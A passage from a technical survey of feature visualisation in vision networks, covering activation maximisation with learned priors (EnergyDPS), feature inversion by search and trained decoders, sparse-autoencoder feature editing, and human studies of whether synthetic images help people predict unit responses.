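All these methods trade activation against resemblance to natural images. Zhou and colleagues state the trade-off as an optimisation problem. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the unit's activation. They look for a distribution of images, $q$, whose average activation is at least $m$ and which otherwise stays as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

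$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$.

To solve this, add a term with multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for the activation target and one with multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \mu = 0,$$

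and therefore

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

This is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with activation. A higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

The most probable image under $q$ is the one that maximises $s(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. Finding it is the penalised search of the previous sections with $R(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, so penalties such as total variation are rough estimates of how improbable an image is.

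An invented example with three kinds of image shows how $\beta$ works. Ordinary photographs have a total probability of about 0.99 and an activation of 0. Photographs that contain the feature have a probability of 0.01 and an activation of 5. Noise patterns that happen to excite the unit have a probability of $10^{-9}$ and an activation of 20. At $\beta = 1$, the three weights are 0.99, $0.01\,e^5 \approx 1.48$ and $10^{-9}e^{20} \approx 0.49$. Dividing by their sum gives each kind's share of $q$:

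| $\beta$ | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with the feature | Noise patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.4% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 0.0001% | over 99.999% |

Raising $\beta$ to get more activation at first increases the share of $q$ made up of photographs with the feature, but then noise takes over. The share of these photographs never rises above about 51%, and noise overtakes them at $\beta \approx 1.07$. If the prior gave noise a probability of $10^{-20}$, noise would overtake them only at $\beta \approx 2.8$, and at $\beta = 2$ they would make up 99.6% of $q$. A good learned prior therefore has to make noise extremely improbable.

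Sampling from $q$ also differs from finding its most probable image. If each of 150,528 pixel values varies independently around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but no sample looks like it, and samples typically lie about 388 standard deviations away. Zhou and colleagues argue that maximisation similarly returns extreme images that are not typical of what excites a unit. This is a reason to sample several images even when the prior is good.

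The same mathematics explains a weakness of prompts. Write $q_\beta$ for the tilted distribution whose average activation is exactly $m$. Any other distribution $q$ that reaches the target satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta).$$

A prompt-based search can choose only among the distributions that some prompt produces. If none of them is close to $q_\beta$, as may happen when a feature is hard to put into words, the last term is large and the images depart further from natural ones than necessary.

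### EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS is Zhou and colleagues' method for drawing samples from the tilted distribution. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with no text input, supplies $p$. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It predicts the finished picture $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$.
2. It removes a little noise, as the diffusion model would do on its own.
3. It runs $\hat x_0$ through the network under study and adds a multiple of $\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0)$, which pushes the image towards higher activation.

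This is only an approximation, because exact sampling would require the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)}\mid x_i]$ at each noise level, where the expectation averages over all the finished pictures that the noisy image could still become. EnergyDPS instead evaluates the activation on a single predicted picture. Early on, this prediction is a blurry average of many possibilities, and the network may respond to it differently than to any of them. Zhou and colleagues accept this approximation because the exact correction is intractable, and learning an approximation would require separate training for every feature. They also switch off the push whenever the activation exceeds a cap, so the samples don't follow the formula exactly.

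EnergyDPS was tested on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 randomly chosen features with high activation, each method was tuned to reach about the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. The average activations were 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS can therefore reach the activation of the best photographs, but because all three methods were tuned to that level, the averages don't show which could reach the highest activation.

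DEXTER did much worse on the one feature for which a result is given, reaching 1.4 while the other methods reached about 15. This fits the argument about prompts, though a single feature is weak evidence.

Four people and two language models then rated the images without knowing which method had made them. For each feature and method, a rater saw four images, described what they had in common, and scored how clearly they showed it, from 1 (couldn't really see a shared concept) to 4 (very clear).

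| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on person 3, who gave MACO almost nothing but 1s. EnergyDPS leads MACO by 0.86 points when averaged over all four people, and by 0.30 without person 3. The paper also reports human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, which don't match the averages of the four people's individual scores (2.02, 1.79 and 2.88).

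These ratings measure only readability. Raters never saw what activates the feature in photographs, so a clear picture would score just as well if it showed the wrong thing. The blinding was probably also incomplete, since MACO and diffusion images look different even without labels.

Sampling images at several activation levels can reveal more about a feature than a single image that maximises its activation. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that low-activation samples showed green surfaces and line markings like those on a tennis court, often without a ball. High-activation samples consistently contained a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more, so maximising activation alone might have shown only the ball.

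### How much of the picture comes from the generator?

The tilted distribution makes the main objection to learned priors precise. If two images activate the unit equally, then

$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

for every value of $\beta$. Take the unit from the first section that responds to bicycle wheels, and suppose that nine in ten photographs of bicycles include a rider. If riders have no effect on the unit, nine in ten samples will still include one. All of these riders come from the prior.

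This would be hard to notice by looking at the images. Suppose a rider raises the activation by 1 and $\beta = 1$. The odds of a rider then rise from 9 to $9e\approx 24.5$, so about 96% of samples include one. Four samples would all include riders about 85% of the time, compared with about 66% if the unit ignored riders. Seeing four cyclists therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the unit responds to riders. To find out, we would need to draw many samples and compare how often riders appear in them with how often they appear when the generator draws bicycles without guidance from the unit.

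A learned generator weakens the causal argument for synthetic images from the first section. Nguyen and colleagues use that argument when they treat grass in a synthetic image of a lawn mower as evidence that the neuron responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may add grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on it.

Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a DINOv3 feature and the image's CLIP similarity to a description of a great white shark. As they increased the similarity from about 4 to 41, the images changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against adding a second objective. The warning also applies to the diffusion model's prior, which could change what an image shows without lowering the activation.

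Zhou and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. The average score for the 100 features on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 0.579 to 0.479, still above MACO's 0.423. A face model is a poor guide to features in general, so its lead over MACO suggests that the score mostly reflects how polished the images look. They say that people should understand the explanations relative to the chosen prior.

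Pennisi and colleagues raise the objection against the 2016 method. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, that method produces images of bees, while DiffExplainer produces flowers with no bee. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer produces an American flag. They argue that the older generator can produce only what was in its training data, so its images hide the classifier's reliance on flowers.

The flowers suggest that flower-like content can raise the "bee" probability, but they don't show that bees fail to activate the output. DiffExplainer also maximises the class probability, whereas the 2016 method maximises the score before the softmax. And switching to Stable Diffusion replaces one generator's bias with another's.

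The best defence of the 2016 method is a set of experiments in which Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed the network. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of normal ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second and blurring them for the third. The generator had never trained on such images, but its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurred details, while its pictures for the normal classes generally did not.

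The generator therefore doesn't force every picture to look natural, and the broad layout, colour and sharpness depend on the network being visualised. Nguyen and colleagues show the images but don't measure the effect. The design may also exaggerate how much an ordinary classifier relies on layout, because these classifiers had to tell whole lamps from cut-up lamps. The experiments don't test for the rider, since they altered whole photographs and never separated an object from its usual surroundings.

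For some classes, such as "school bus", the pictures rarely showed a whole object. Only about 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views of five such classes into new classes and retrained the classifier. With the same generator, the new pictures showed complete buses and standing terriers. The earlier partial views had apparently come from the training photographs rather than from a limit of the generator.

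They also followed one classifier through training. The pictures for "swimming trunks" first showed people against blue ocean, then gradually changed to show the clothing itself after about 300,000 updates. Only the classifier changed, so the generator alone can't explain why the ocean disappeared.

The generator worked less well on networks whose architecture differed from that of the network that supplied its codes. It was trained on ImageNet but still gave good images for an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of places. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the mismatch with the generator or the difficulty of passing gradients through deeper networks. Either way, a worse image from this generator doesn't show that a network has learned worse features.

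EnergyDPS makes a similar comparison within one network. Zhou and colleagues used the same diffusion model to make images for 100 single neurons and 100 sparse features, and GPT-5.4 rated both sets. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features had a clear enough concept. Because the generator was the same for both, the gap suggests that readability also depends on whether the unit responds to one coherent thing, though the ratings come from a single language model.

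### What if the generator never sees a photograph?

Researchers can separate a generator's architecture from what it has learned about photographs. Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a generator from scratch with only a classifier to guide it in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*. They gave the generator a class and some random numbers, and trained it to produce images that the classifier assigned to that class with high confidence. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and further loss terms to encourage the images to differ from one another, but no term compared the images with real ones.

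The classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They assigned the intended labels with nearly perfect confidence, although Suhail and Sethi describe the images as distinctly different from anything in the training data. The researchers were looking for such images, and the terms that encourage variety may have made the images stranger. Still, the experiment shows that passing the search through a neural network isn't enough to keep it near photographs. In the 2016 method, the search probably stayed near photographs mainly because the generator had been trained on them.

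A prior learned from photographs can remove speckle but still allow adversarial examples, because a natural-looking image can fool a classifier. *NatADiff*, a method from 2025, steers a diffusion model towards images that belong to one class but contain structural elements of another. People should see the first class in these images, while the classifier chooses the second.

Such errors can also help people understand what a unit detects. Augustin and colleagues started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a component of the classifier's last layer that earlier work had linked to "great white shark". The search changed the surface of the water. The boat and the alligator remained visible and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark".

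## Can a trained decoder recover what features encode?

Activation maximisation looks for any image that excites a chosen unit. Feature inversion instead starts from a real photograph, records a whole layer's activations, and uses only those activations to look for an image that would reproduce them. The result indicates how much of the photograph the layer retains. It doesn't explain any individual unit unless someone changes that unit's activation before inverting the layer.

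Inversion can use a search that adjusts the pixels of one image until its activations match the target, or a decoder that learns from many photographs to turn activations into images in a single pass. Decoders are faster and can give more natural pictures, but they also learn things about photographs that the layer may not contain.

### Inversion by search

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start from random noise and minimise

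$$R(x) + C\,\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2},$$

where $\Phi_0$ holds the photograph's activations in one layer and $\Phi(x)$ those of the image under construction. The image prior $R$ penalises total variation and extreme pixel values, and $C$ sets how closely the activations have to match. With a large enough $C$, the relative error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers of AlexNet. With a suitable $C$ for each layer, the network usually gave at least 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original photograph.

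Reconstructions from the first layers recovered almost the whole photograph. Those from the fully connected layers showed parts of the object, sometimes repeated at different positions and sizes. Even the 1,000 class scores retained some details of the particular picture. To find out what a layer ignores, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from several random starts and compared the results. The reconstructions matched the recorded activations about equally well, except with the smallest $C$, so the differences between them mostly come from what the layer ignores rather than from failed searches.

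In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a similar search without an image prior. They call the results model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. If an image matches a photograph at one layer of a feedforward network, it also matches at every later layer, so the network must produce the same output for both. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random photographs' activations match each other, and the network assigned it the same class as the photograph.

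People sorted metamers made for ten standard vision networks into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and ended near chance, about 6%, although the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers more recognisable, but in every network tested, the late ones remained much harder to recognise than natural images. A network's resistance to adversarial examples only partly explained how recognisable its metamers were. When people failed to recognise a metamer, other networks tended to fail too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

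A late layer responds in nearly the same way to a huge range of images, and the prior determines which of them the search returns. Mahendran and Vedaldi's scattered animal parts and Feather and colleagues' noise are therefore both valid solutions. In a small study by Mahendran and Vedaldi, 13 people compared reconstructions made with different amounts of regularisation. They found reconstructions with at least a little regularisation easier to understand at every layer tested, and heavily regularised ones easier at the deepest layers.

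Many different activations can also lead back to the same image. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the activations of 64 photographs before inverting them. In the early and middle layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network, the search still recovered the photographs accurately when the noisy activations were at a correlation distance of about 0.7 from the originals (correlation distance is one minus the correlation). By their formula, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ produces a distance $c$ when

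$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} \approx \frac{1}{(1-c)^2}-1,$$

where $h$ stands for the original activations. A distance of 0.7 therefore takes noise with about ten times the variance of the activations themselves. Recovery is possible because these layers contain far more numbers than they need to describe the image. Most of the noise has no counterpart in any image, so the search can't fit it and effectively ignores it.

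Onoo and colleagues produced the images with an untrained network whose structure favours smooth pictures, deliberately avoiding generators trained on photographs. To see how much of the recovery came from this prior, they applied it directly to noisy pixels, without VGG19. Recovery then worked only up to an average distance of 0.32, against 0.73 to 0.81 for the three earliest layers tested. The advantage shrank and then disappeared in deeper layers, where the figures fell to 0.40 and then 0.11.

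### Why a decoder returns an average

A basic decoder learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and the original photograph. Suppose that many photographs produce the same activations, and that a certain pixel is 0.2 in half of them and 0.8 in the other half. If the decoder outputs $c$ for this pixel, its average error is

$$\tfrac12(c-0.2)^2+\tfrac12(c-0.8)^2.$$

The average squared error is smallest at $c=0.5$, where it equals 0.09. Outputting 0.2 or 0.8 would give 0.18. The decoder therefore learns to output a mid-grey that appears in none of the photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi warned that trained decoders may return such an "average pre-image", which makes them less suitable for studying which details of an image a layer does not determine.

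The blur is somewhat useful because it tends to appear where the activations don't determine what the image looked like. But the average also depends on the decoder's training photographs. If the pixel were 0.8 in nine out of ten matching photographs and 0.2 in the tenth, the best output would be $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The output would change from 0.5 to 0.74 even though the activations were the same.

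A generative decoder also learns to make its output look real, so it has to output either 0.2 or 0.8, even though the activations don't determine which. The picture is sharper, but if the decoder outputs each value half the time, its average squared error is 0.18, twice that of the blurry picture.

Mahendran and Vedaldi made an early comparison of learned reconstruction with search, using HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in an image. HOGgle, which learns to reconstruct images from HOG, took 2 to 3 seconds per image, while their search took 60. When they computed HOG again from the reconstructions, the error was 60.1% for HOGgle and 36.6% for the search. In a related test that visualised object detectors, HOGgle drew stronger and straighter edges than the search did, such as along the roof of a car. They suggest that these edges may come from the natural images HOGgle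 learned from.

### Decoding class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained two kinds of decoder for convolutional classifiers in 2016. The first minimised pixel error and gave blurry images. The second had the same training goals as the generator that Nguyen and colleagues searched through, and gave considerably better images. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues looked at eleven examples that Dosovitskiy and Brox had decoded from class scores, and judged that people could identify the object in only about half.

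Teterwak and colleagues trained a more powerful decoder, based on BigGAN, for the same task. It draws a 64 × 64 image from a classifier's 1,000 class scores and 120 random numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to detect images that look artificial or don't fit the scores, and the decoder learns to produce images that avoid detection. The pictures preserve much more than the class, including colours, textures and backgrounds. They often lose the exact number of objects, their positions, and the picture's left-right orientation.

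They trained separate decoders for an adversarially robust ResNet-152, an ordinary ResNet-152 and an ordinary Inception-V3. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions of 64 photographs and picked the one closer to the original. They chose the robust network's reconstruction over the ordinary ResNet's 76.5% of the time. A decoder doesn't follow the classifier's gradients, so the better gradients of robust networks can't explain this preference. The robust network's class scores seem to retain more of the photograph, or at least retain it in a form that is easier to decode.

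In 87.5% of comparisons on the robust network, the same four people preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's. An automatic measure of perceptual similarity slightly favoured the older decoder (0.309 against 0.314, lower being better), probably because it was trained to minimise a very similar measure. A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a better decoder recovered much more from the same scores.

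A decoded image can also look realistic without being accurate. Images decoded from Inception often looked more like photographs than those from the ordinary ResNet, but matched the originals less closely. One showed a red T-shirt as purple, with a very different design.

### Comparing encoders by reconstruction

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used decoders to compare vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations for other systems to use. They mainly compared SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and SigLIP2, which also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and reproduce its own outputs. For each encoder, they trained a decoder with squared error on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection, keeping the encoder fixed. They used CLIP and SigLIP2 to measure how similar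 the reconstructions were to the originals.

SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four image sizes. The difference was statistically significant by both measures, but the tiny p-values show only that it is consistent, not that it is large. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute it to the training tasks, especially those that involve the image itself. This is plausible, but the models' training also differed in language, since SigLIP learned from English text only and SigLIP2 from many languages. The decoder received each activation vector rescaled to length 1, so it couldn't use any information in the original lengths.

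They also edited the activations before decoding them. They took pairs of photographs, one original and one with its red and blue channels swapped, and learned a single rotation that turns the activations of the first into those of the second. When they applied this rotation to the activations of new photographs, the decoded images showed the swapped colours. As a check, they swapped the channels in the pixels instead, then encoded and decoded the altered photographs, and got nearly the same pictures.

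A second edit turned the activations of grey photographs into those of colour ones. It worked well for things with predictable colours, such as grass, sky and skin. The grey photograph doesn't contain the green of the grass, so the encoder, the edit or the decoder must have learned it from other images.

### Editing one sparse feature and decoding the result

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder to explain single units. The researchers want to separate properties that occur together even in the same part of an image, such as the colour and texture of the same feathers. Their method, RecSAEI, raises or lowers one sparse autoencoder feature in a real photograph's activations and decodes the result, so that people can compare the two pictures.

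They applied it to two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP2. Each divides an image into 256 patches and represents each patch $p$ by a vector $h_p$ of 1,024 numbers. The sparse autoencoder re-expresses this vector using a list of 16,384 features. If feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ and direction $w_k$, multiplying its activation by $\gamma$ gives

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

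Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. Gu and colleagues add the resulting change to the original vector because a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds its input perfectly, and its errors would otherwise alter the picture too. They edit only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation, but always at least four. The edited vectors then go through the network's last layer and into a ready-made decoder.

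One feature was active on pale tail feathers, but the photographs didn't show whether it responded to the colour, the pose of the tail or the bird being in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter without changing the bird's pose.

To test the explanations, Gu and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, and asked which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs came from ImageNet and three collections with finely divided categories (two of birds and one of cars). For each collection and encoder, they drew 1,000 features at random from those that met their criteria and chose five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other.

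There were four kinds of image explanation:

- photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap of where it is active;
- these photographs together with decoded versions in which the feature is lower and higher;
- strongly activating photographs together with weakly activating ones;
- all of these images combined.

For comparison, the judge also worked from a one-sentence description that the same model wrote after seeing the strongly activating photographs. Random guessing would score 50%.

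| Photographs and encoder | Text | Strong | Strong + decoded | Strong + weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB birds, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB birds, SigLIP2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
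| Cars, SigLIP2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Adding ordinary, weakly activating photographs to the strongly activating ones improved accuracy by 5.0 points on average. Adding decoded images to both kinds of photograph improved it in seven of the eight rows, by a further 1.0 point on average over all eight. The decoded images therefore seem to add a little new information, but a well-chosen set of real photographs adds more.

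Even this small gain is uncertain. If the pairs were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the choice of features adds further uncertainty. Two smaller tests, each with 200 NABirds features from DINOv3, gave 70.6% and 63.4% for strongly activating photographs alone, apparently under the same conditions. The judge's printed instructions also mention a heatmap when it sees all the images, but not when it sees only strong and weak photographs. If the judge saw no heatmap in the second case, the heatmap could explain part of the gain.

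A further limitation is that the judge was a model and no people took part. The results show that one model can use the decoded images, which is weaker evidence that a person could. The model may also have matched the test photographs to the examples by overall appearance, without working out what the feature stands for. In a check on 200 features, Gu and colleagues had the model first write a sentence from the images and then judge from that sentence alone. Accuracy was 67.3% with strong and weak photographs and 67.1% when decoded images were added, so any benefit from the decoded images was lost in the one-sentence description.

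Gu and colleagues may have made the method look less useful by leaving out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. Ferrando and colleagues found that explanations based on photographs often go wrong for background features, so an edited picture might help most there.

### Features of the whole image

Vision transformers such as DINOv3 also have a summary vector for the whole image, the CLS token, which is closer to the network's final predictions than the patches are. The decoder accepts only patches, so Gu and colleagues had to change features of the summary vector indirectly. For each patch, they computed the gradient $g_p$ of the chosen summary feature and measured how far it pointed along each patch feature's direction, $q_{p,k}=g_p\cdot w_k$. They then scored the patch features by

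$$\sigma_k=\sum_p |z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}|,$$

which is high only for features that are both active in the photograph and influential. The edit moves the patches along a weighted sum of the $K$ highest-scoring directions. In one example, it gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

Gu and colleagues compared this with an edit of the same size along the raw gradient. They measured the summary feature inside the network right after the edit, and again after decoding the image and passing it back through the encoder.

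| Edit | Relative size | Change inside the network | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Raw gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

Unconstrained activation maximisation would follow the raw gradient, which is applied here to a layer's activations instead of pixels. Editing in this direction raises the feature enormously inside the network, but at the larger edit size the decoded image collapses and activates the feature less than the unedited reconstruction does. Restricting the edit to features already active in the photograph works as a kind of image prior. Most of the activation inside the network is lost, but the feature is stronger in the decoded image.

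### Present in the activations or supplied by the decoder?

If a decoded image shows a bird with a white tail, the colour may have been encoded in the layer's activations, or the decoder may have added it because similar birds in its training photographs had white tails. Either could reasonably be called "restored", but only the first is evidence about the network.

One check is to pass the decoded image back through the network and measure the activation again. Gu and colleagues did this for edits of single patch features, the kind they used in the 5,000-pair tests. The feature changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. For features of the summary vector, the figure was 87.0%. Roughly a third of the patch edits therefore failed to change the feature as intended, which may be one reason these edits helped the judge so little.

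Teterwak and colleagues ran a similar check on whole reconstructions. When the robust classifier had labelled a photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time. The figure for the ordinary ResNet was 49.3%. Both are well below the 80% that Mahendran and Vedaldi usually reached by search, although the decoded pictures look far more natural. The networks and image sizes differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gap may be due to the methods, since a search adjusts each image until the activations match, while a decoder produces its image in one pass and is also trained to make it look real.

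An image that fails this check represents the activations poorly, but passing doesn't make it faithful. Feather and colleagues' metamers pass almost perfectly, and many of them look like noise. A decoded image of a cyclist could also pass even if the feature responds only to the wheels.

Drawing several pictures from the same activations helps show which details the decoder added. When Teterwak and colleagues kept the class scores fixed and changed the decoder's random numbers, the pose, size and position of objects changed a little and some pictures flipped from left to right, so these details can't have come from the scores. Details that stay the same may not have come from the scores either, because a decoder trained only on pictures of cyclists would add a rider every time, even if the scores didn't encode one.

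Where possible, it is better to check what a decoder shows by making the same change in a real image. Teterwak and colleagues found that adding a constant to all the robust network's class scores changed the contrast and sharpness of the decoded picture. When they brightened real photographs, the robust network's scores shifted systematically with brightness, so the decoder had picked up a real property of the scores. Yet adding a constant to every score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the classifier does not use this shift in its prediction. A decoder can therefore recover information that is present in a layer but plays no part in the decision someone wants to explain.

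The remaining test is to keep the network fixed and change the decoder's training photographs. For example, one decoder could be trained on photographs where most bicycles have riders, and another on photographs where few do. If both decoded the same activations and a rider appeared only in the first decoder's image, the rider came from that decoder's training. Existing results can't show how much the training photographs contribute, because Teterwak and colleagues and Allakhverdov and colleagues each used a single collection of photographs to train their decoders, and Gu and colleagues used one ready-made decoder per encoder. Allakhverdov and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder may give implausible results for activations unlike those it was trained on, but they leave open how large this problem is.

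When Teterwak and colleagues turned photographs on their side, the decoded animals came out badly distorted, while textures such as brushwood survived fairly well. The classifier and the decoder had both learned almost entirely from upright animals, so either could have caused the distortion.

### Could a decoder make an unreadable visualisation readable?

A decoder trained on photographs might make the results of activation maximisation easier to read. An unconstrained search for "bicycle" returns speckle, but someone could record the activations that the speckle produces in some layer and have the decoder reconstruct an image from them.

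Teterwak and colleagues decoded the class scores of adversarial examples, which they made by changing each pixel of a photograph by up to 0.1 until the classifier gave a wrong label. The robust network's reconstructions looked about as good as those of the unaltered photographs, but some of the ordinary network's were clearly worse. In one, a fire engine changed colour and shape so much that it no longer looked like a fire engine. The reconstructions showed that the attack changed much of what the ordinary network's scores encode, but not what in the altered pixels caused the change.

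The result would be harder to interpret if the image were speckle from an unconstrained search. If the decoder received the class scores, a very high score for "bicycle" might make it draw a bicycle from the label alone, whatever the speckle contained. Activations from an earlier layer would avoid this shortcut, but they would probably lie far from anything in the decoder's training data. The decoded images might then collapse, as they did with Gu and colleagues' raw-gradient edits.

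An untrained prior doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Onoo and colleagues also tried to invert images of random noise, and could not recover them even from slightly perturbed activations at any layer of VGG19. They take this as evidence about how VGG19 represents such images. But the untrained network they used to generate images suppresses fine detail, so it may have been unable to produce the noise.

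If the decoder returned a clear bicycle, the next step would be to pass that picture back through the network. If the picture excited the bicycle unit but matched few of the speckle's other activations, the decoder would have replaced the speckle with a different image that excites the same unit. This would not show what the unit had responded to in the speckle.

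## Can people predict a unit's response from these images?

The cyclist picture from the first section came from a unit that responds to bicycle wheels. Suppose someone gives the picture the top rating for clarity but concludes that the unit detects riders. If asked whether the unit will respond more to a photograph of a parked bicycle or one of a man on a horse, they will choose the man on the horse and be wrong. The rating could not have revealed this mistake because it records only whether the person could make sense of the picture, whereas a prediction can be checked against the unit's response.

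Much of the evidence from people so far is ratings, such as the scores for VITAL and EnergyDPS. Zhou and colleagues also measured how similar the raters' written descriptions of each feature were, since clear images should lead different people to similar words. But raters can agree on a description, such as "cyclist", even if the unit responds to something else, such as a wheel.

### The two-choice task

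Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the prediction test on which much later work builds. In its standard form, a trial works as follows:

1. On one side of the screen, a person sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit. On the other side are nine that activate it as little as possible. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs.
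2. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The person picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and gives a confidence level from 1 to 3.

Guessing would give 50%. The units were channels of GoogLeNet, and the synthetic images came from the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks made predictions for 45 channels. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. The synthetic images helped, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. With photographs, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were highly confident more often.

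These percentages make the difference look smaller than it is, because half of all guesses are right. If a person either knows the answer or guesses, an accuracy of $p$ means that they knew the answer in a fraction $2p-1$ of trials. That fraction is 64% for synthetic images and 84% for photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references. The bracketed figures in the table are the implied shares of known answers.

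| Experiment | References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% (64%) | 92% (84%) |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% (44%) | 91% (82%) |
| Second | One strong | 65% (30%) | 73% (46%) |

People therefore learned fairly little from a single synthetic image, which is how many papers present a unit. The result for synthetic images also fell by ten points between the two experiments under the same presentation, while the result for photographs hardly changed. The choice of channels may explain this drop better than the inclusion of non-experts in the second experiment, since they did about as well as the experts. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment had been hand-picked as easy to interpret, although they were only slightly easier than the others and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

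Participants also rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a unit's photographs, for three channels that looked interpretable. The ratings varied greatly between people and were neutral on average, yet the same people predicted responses well above chance. Ratings can therefore understate as well as overstate how much people learn from an image. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants answered correctly.

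### Is the comparison fair to synthetic images?

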